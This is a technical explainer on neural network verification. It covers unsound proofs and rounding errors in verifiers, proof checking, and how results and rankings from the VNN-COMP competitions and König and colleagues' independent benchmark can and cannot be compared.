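The counts combine false proofs with reported violations for which the tool supplied no valid counterexample. Only the false proofs cast doubt on certified accuracy. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them to a file. This bug probably explains most of Agate's 955 errors, so Agate may have found real violations but recorded them incorrectly.

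The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum don't show which fault was more common. Two other tools agree that 662 of the 1,080 checks on sentence classifiers have counterexamples. NeuralSAT found valid counterexamples for 573 of them and made 86 errors. Those errors could be false proofs for some of the rest, or violations it reported correctly but with invalid counterexamples.

The SAT ReLU networks encode logic puzzles, much like the 3-SAT construction described earlier. Their valid counterexamples lie exactly on an output threshold, so a tiny rounding error can change a verdict. This may explain the errors of CORA and SuperSimple, but a programming error could produce the same counts. SuperSimple combines an attack with an incomplete verifier, so incomplete methods can also make errors.

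A low error count doesn't prove that a tool is sound either, because the organisers normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimization, and if none of the outputs it finds breaks the required condition, it may report that the condition always holds. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers accepted 204 of them and recorded only two errors for the tool.

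ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks on vision transformers, while αβ-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's proofs. However, the benchmark's designers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining images may not reveal unsound verifiers. Marabou also reported proofs for the entire vision-transformer benchmark in 2023, but Zhou and colleagues note that those proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's results may all be correct, but the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for that.

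### Safe rounding, higher precision and independent checking

The main remedies protect against different errors:

| Remedy | Rounding in the verifier | Programming error in the verifier | Rounding in the deployed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher precision | usually reduces the error | no protection | no protection |
| Safe rounding | full protection | no protection | only if the order of operations is known |
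| Required margin of 2τ | protection if τ also allows for it | no protection | protection if τ is valid |
| Second verifier | may expose it | may expose it, unless both share the faulty code | no protection |
| Proof checker | exposes false proofs | exposes false proofs if it reads the network correctly | no protection |

Higher precision is the easiest fix to adopt where a tool supports it. αβ-CROWN, for example, can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers takes twice the memory and is usually slower on graphics processors. It makes errors near the boundary less likely but doesn't rule them out.

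Safe rounding gives a guarantee for the real-number network, but it widens the ranges slightly, so a proof can fail when the margin is very small. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on ordinary processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used a machine without a graphics processor in the 2025 competition. They chose one with a graphics processor in 2026, so their claim may not cover all the 2026 results.

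Deployed networks can also avoid floating point. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a fixed number of digits after the point. Its rounding error has a known limit, so a verifier can account for it and produce proofs that hold for the deployed network.

### How a program can check a proof

A verifier can record its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that developers then need to establish only that the checker is correct, which is easier than doing so for a large verifier optimized for speed.

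*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a system for Marabou. The proof contains the tree of cases that the search examined and, for each final case, the numbers needed to show that it contains no counterexample. The two-neuron network with $c = 2.5$ shows how this works. A counterexample would need $h_1+h_2 \ge 2.5$. If both neurons are on, then

$$h_1 = x_1+x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1-x_2, \qquad x_1 \le 1.$$

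Adding the two equations and twice the inequality gives $h_1+h_2 \le 2$, so this case contains no counterexample. The proof stores the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, and the checker only has to multiply and add. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker also confirms that the final cases together cover every possibility.

If rounding has caused Marabou to produce a false proof, the calculation fails in at least one final case and the checker warns the user. Checking doesn't require division, which makes the arithmetic more stable.

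These proofs can be very long. The network with ten copies of the two-neuron pair needed 59,049 final cases when its worst-case margin was 0.5, and each case would need its own multipliers. A counterexample is only a single input. A method that always produced short proofs of robustness would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in computer science, and may not exist.

Marabou also records many intermediate deductions during the search, which take up memory and slow the checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten the proofs. The best algorithm reduced proof size by an average of 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%. These savings are relative to the original proofs, so they don't measure how much time producing a proof adds to an ordinary verification run.

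The checker can contain errors too. Marabou's original checker, written in C++, used floating-point arithmetic, which raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Its developers formally proved that the checking algorithm is correct, including the version of the Farkas lemma it uses. More reliable checking tends to be slower, and an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offers several modes that balance reliability against speed.

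Proof production still depends on the verifier, and Zhou and colleagues note that existing systems can't check the results of most other tools. The competition doesn't yet require proofs of robustness, but Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal and cite growing research, including *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also developed NeuralSAT.

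## How far can published times and solved counts be compared?

Published times and solved counts are comparable only if the verifiers checked the same inputs on the same network, with the same ε and similar computing resources. Few papers allow such a comparison. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that the field has no agreed protocol, and that researchers typically test a new verifier on a few networks, often ones created for that purpose.

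### What has to match

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still take different amounts of time to verify. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable, so its output is simply $z$. A developer could replace it with two neurons:

$$z = 2 + \max(0,\,z-2) - \max(0,\,2-z).$$

Comparing published times and solved counts requires the same network file, not just matching architectures and test accuracies. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a program called Relusplitter, which makes networks harder to verify by replacing stable neurons with pairs of unstable ones, without changing the network's scores or adversarial accuracy.

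The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the inputs. In the 2026 competition, a traffic-sign benchmark uses values of ε from 1 to 15, while a benchmark of vision transformers uses 1/255. If the traffic-sign pixels run from 0 to 255, as those values suggest, then ε = 1 is the same change as 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some networks also divide each pixel by a standard deviation before the first layer. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel change of 2/255 becomes 8/255 after this division.

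The test images have to match because a few difficult ones can take up most of the total time. The time limit has to match too, but a faster machine can do more work within the same limit. Memory can matter as much as time. In König and colleagues' study, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of 2,500 MNIST checks with a 3 GB limit. More memory hardly helped, because most of those checks then ran out of time.

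Parallel computing can make the time per image misleading. Suppose verifier A uses all 64 cores of a machine and takes 10 seconds per image, while verifier B uses one core and takes 320 seconds. A is 32 times faster on a single image, but B can check 64 images in 320 seconds by running one copy on each core, while A needs 640 seconds.

Start-up time can make up most of the total time on easy checks. On one check from the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list 1.11 seconds for PyRAT and 1.12 for nnenum. These times appear to exclude start-up time, which they measured as 7.5 seconds for PyRAT and 0.9 for nnenum. With start-up included, PyRAT would take about 8.6 seconds and nnenum about 2.0.

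### An independent comparison of eight verifiers

König and colleagues tested eight exact verifiers on 79 networks from earlier research, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They sampled 100 images per network and allowed an hour for each check. Five verifiers ran on one core of an ordinary processor (CPU) with 3 GB of memory, and the other three used a graphics processor (GPU). The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

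Every tool ran with its default settings, as a non-specialist would probably run it. The table shows how many of 2,500 checks per dataset each tool solved on ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
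| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| At least one CPU tool | CPU | 1,913 | 972 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| At least one GPU tool | GPU | 2,308 | 2,364 |

Many checks failed because the tool stopped with an error, not because the proof was hard. Every CPU tool did this on at least 1,400 of the CIFAR-10 checks, mostly because it could not process the network. Neurify solved 37% of all the CIFAR-10 checks but 83% of the 1,100 that didn't produce such an error. The CPU tools also ran through a common interface, DNNV, which contained an outdated version of VeriNet.

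### How a change of set-up can look like progress

König and colleagues also analysed the results of the 2022 competition, where β-CROWN outperformed the other GPU verifiers on almost every check. In their own study, BaDNB solved 504 more CIFAR-10 checks than β-CROWN, a lead of 20 percentage points. BaDNB had not entered the 2022 competition, so a reader comparing the two reports might conclude that it had overtaken the leading method.

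The details don't support that conclusion. Only about 20 of β-CROWN's 672 unsolved CIFAR-10 checks reached the time limit. Nearly all the others ended in errors, most of them unexplained. Competition developers see the benchmarks beforehand and adapt their tools to them, so they would normally fix such errors. König and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of results mainly to their larger and more varied collection of networks, since the competition used only 17 for comparable checks. That may be true overall, but BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 more likely comes from running β-CROWN without any adaptation.

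BaDNB's lead also has little to do with certified accuracy. The three GPU tools together proved robustness in only 102 of the CIFAR-10 checks, so BaDNB must have solved at least 402 of its 504 by finding counterexamples.

### Do different tools solve different inputs?

König and colleagues found that no verifier was best on every check, and even the strongest missed some that others solved. To measure this, they computed each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of checks that it alone solved. On MNIST, β-CROWN solved the most checks of any GPU verifier but had a marginal contribution of practically zero, because it solved almost none that both of the other two missed.

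Marginal contribution can undervalue similar tools. If two tools solve the same 100 checks, each has a marginal contribution of zero. König and colleagues therefore also use the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added. In this example, each tool's Shapley value is 50. β-CROWN had the highest Shapley value of the GPU tools on MNIST.

Combining tools helped modestly. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 MNIST checks, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with an hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 checks, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. Running all three GPU tools would add 61 checks to β-CROWN's total on MNIST and 32 to BaDNB's on CIFAR-10, but would use up to three times as much GPU time.

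The ranking of the tools also depended on ε. König and colleagues repeated the checks at nine values from 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, most of the other CPU tools solved far more checks than Marabou at small ε, but Marabou matched or beat them at large ε.

To compare CPU and GPU tools fairly, König and colleagues looked up the rental prices of similar machines. The GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN's total on MNIST fell by only two checks, to 2,245, and BaDNB's on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,332 to 2,217. Both still solved far more than any CPU tool had in an hour. König and colleagues call the comparison illustrative because it depends on rental prices for machines they didn't use.

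### How the annual competition scores tools

The competition removes some of these differences by running every tool on the same checks. Each team chooses one of three rented machines that cost the same per hour. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU, one with 8 virtual CPUs and the other with 32. In 2026, the time limits for the checks in two benchmarks added up to 11.5 and 15 hours, exceeding the six-hour maximum.

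A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided check, and it loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, and add up the scores. The table shows some of the 2026 results from the main set of 24 benchmarks.

| Place | Tool | Score | Checks solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
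| 1 | αβ-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. For the best tool, each check is worth 8.3 points in a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, which has 12 checks, but 0.09 points in a benchmark of sentence classifiers, which has 1,080. More than half of αβ-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where αβ-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples.

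A tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. On the vision transformers, αβ-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points because ACT reported 200 proofs. Without ACT, the same 123 would have earned 100.

The penalty for one incorrect result cancels the points from 15 correct ones. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the sentence-classifier checks, but its 86 errors reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Zero is the minimum benchmark score, so further errors there would not have lowered its total. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT overall.

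Contradictory answers can both earn points because of the tolerance for rounding errors. On a cruise-control benchmark from a smaller, separately ranked set, αβ-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 50 checks, so the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one of them.

### What a rank shows about cost

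A tool's rank depends on how many kinds of network it supports as well as how well it performs on them. Bright solved more checks than NNV but finished two places lower. Bright averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks where it had results, while NNV averaged about 60 on 19.

The rules limit what a team can spend on each check, since all the machines have the same hourly price and each check has a fixed cutoff. But a tool that uses all the allowed time gets the same 10 points as one that finishes immediately. On the first aircraft-control check, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and NNV took 98.3 seconds. NNV's run therefore cost about 100 times as much, but this did not affect the score.

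The scores also leave out the time that developers spend adapting their tools. A user with a new network may have to do similar tuning before a tool performs as well as it did in the competition. The price of other software that the tools need is left out too. For example, CORA and NNV need a MATLAB licence, and αβ-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence on some benchmarks.

### Why solved rates differ between benchmarks

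In 2026, three tools solved every check on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the best tool solved 80% of the checks.

| Tool | ACAS Xu proofs | ACAS Xu counterexamples | ACAS Xu solved | CIFAR-100 proofs | CIFAR-100 counterexamples | CIFAR-100 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
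| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% | 125 | 33 | 79.0% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% | 88 | 31 | 59.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% | 104 | 33 | 68.5% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% | 0 | 33 | 16.5% |

ACAS Xu has 186 checks on 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per check and never finished some, but the 2026 cutoff was 116 seconds. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, and its cutoff was 100 seconds.

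The solved rates for ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 are not adversarial accuracies. Each ACAS Xu check tests whether a network gives acceptable advice throughout a range of flight situations, so there are no labelled test images to count. On CIFAR-100, αβ-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 checks, or 63.5%, but the benchmark's designers had first removed the images that CROWN could prove robust and kept only a small proportion of images with known counterexamples. The 63.5% therefore applies to a selected group of images and could be above or below the networks' certified accuracy on the full test set.

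An invented example shows how much this selection matters. Suppose an attack finds counterexamples for 450 of 1,000 test images, counting the misclassified ones, and a fast bound proves another 400 robust. Of the remaining 150, an exact verifier proves 75 robust and finds counterexamples for 15.

| Images in the benchmark | Number | Solved | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 94% | 47.5% |
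| Without those the fast bound proved | 600 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Only those left by both the bound and the attack | 150 | 60% | 50% |

The network and verifier are the same in every row, but only the 47.5% is the certified accuracy on the full test set.

The SuperSimple baseline helps show how much of a solved rate comes from methods that need little computation. Konstantin Kaulen built it from PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, without any exact search. Across the main benchmarks, it found 85% as many counterexamples as αβ-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 checks, so exact search could solve at most one more.

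The main benchmarks contain 467 networks, which have between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. They include fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, small vision transformers and binarized networks. Their applications include image recognition, aircraft control, databases and power grids.

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a check is. αβ-CROWN solved all 18 checks on the largest network, VGGNet-16, although in some of them the adversary could change only one pixel. On the traffic-sign networks, which have fewer than two million parameters, it solved 36 of 45 checks by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine.

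### Can ranks from different years show progress?

Changes in rank between years are weak evidence of progress. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, but both competition reports list the same version of its code. Unless one of those listings is out of date, its lower rank came entirely from changes in the competition and the other tools. The main set grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, more teams took part, and the organisers made the rules for counterexamples stricter. PyRAT came third in both years, but it ran on a different type of machine each time.

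Even within one year, the ranking can depend on the scoring method. When Kaulen and colleagues tried a second method in the 2025 report, NNV and nnenum swapped places. That year's competition also dropped the speed bonus that earlier ones had awarded, so older scores measure something slightly different.

ACAS Xu is best suited to comparisons over time because its networks and questions are fixed, but the cutoff and hardware still have to match. The number of checks solved can no longer improve, because the leading tools already solve them all. The CIFAR-100 images are a random sample, so a small change in the solved rate could come from sampling error. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

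Some of König and colleagues' findings are out of date because of newer tools. In their study, few verifiers could handle networks with activation functions other than ReLU. In the 2026 competition, six tools solved every check on a benchmark that includes sigmoid, a smooth activation function. Of the verifiers that König and colleagues tested, only nnenum and β-CROWN, now part of αβ-CROWN, were still competing. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was new, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

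The case for combining tools may also be weaker now, because Vibecheck solved more checks than αβ-CROWN on only one of the 24 main benchmarks, and by a single check. However, tools with equal totals can solve different checks, and these results are for tuned tools. Repeating König and colleagues' experiment with current tools at their default settings would be a better test.

### What a report needs to include

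Readers can work out the bounds and the cost for themselves if a report gives these details:

| Details to report | Why readers need them |
|---|---|
| Network file and any rescaling of the inputs | To check the same classifier |
| ε, type of perturbation set and pixel scale | To know what the adversary may change |
| List of test images and any filtering | To know which group the percentages describe |
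| Numbers of misclassified images, proofs, counterexamples, timeouts and errors | To calculate both bounds on adversarial accuracy |
| Result and running time for each image | To recalculate the results for a shorter cutoff and see which images each tool solved |
| Cutoff, memory limit and whether times include set-up | To compare the resources for each check |
| Machine, cores or GPUs per check, and number of checks run at once | To estimate the total computing time and its price |
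| Verifier and solver versions, numerical precision and settings | To repeat the run |
| How the researchers chose the settings, and the time this took | To include the cost of tuning |
| Attack, number of steps and number of restarts | To judge how hard the researchers searched for counterexamples |

An image is undecided if the verifier times out or hits a software error on it. If a report gives only the share of images that its exact verifier solved, readers can't calculate either bound on adversarial accuracy.
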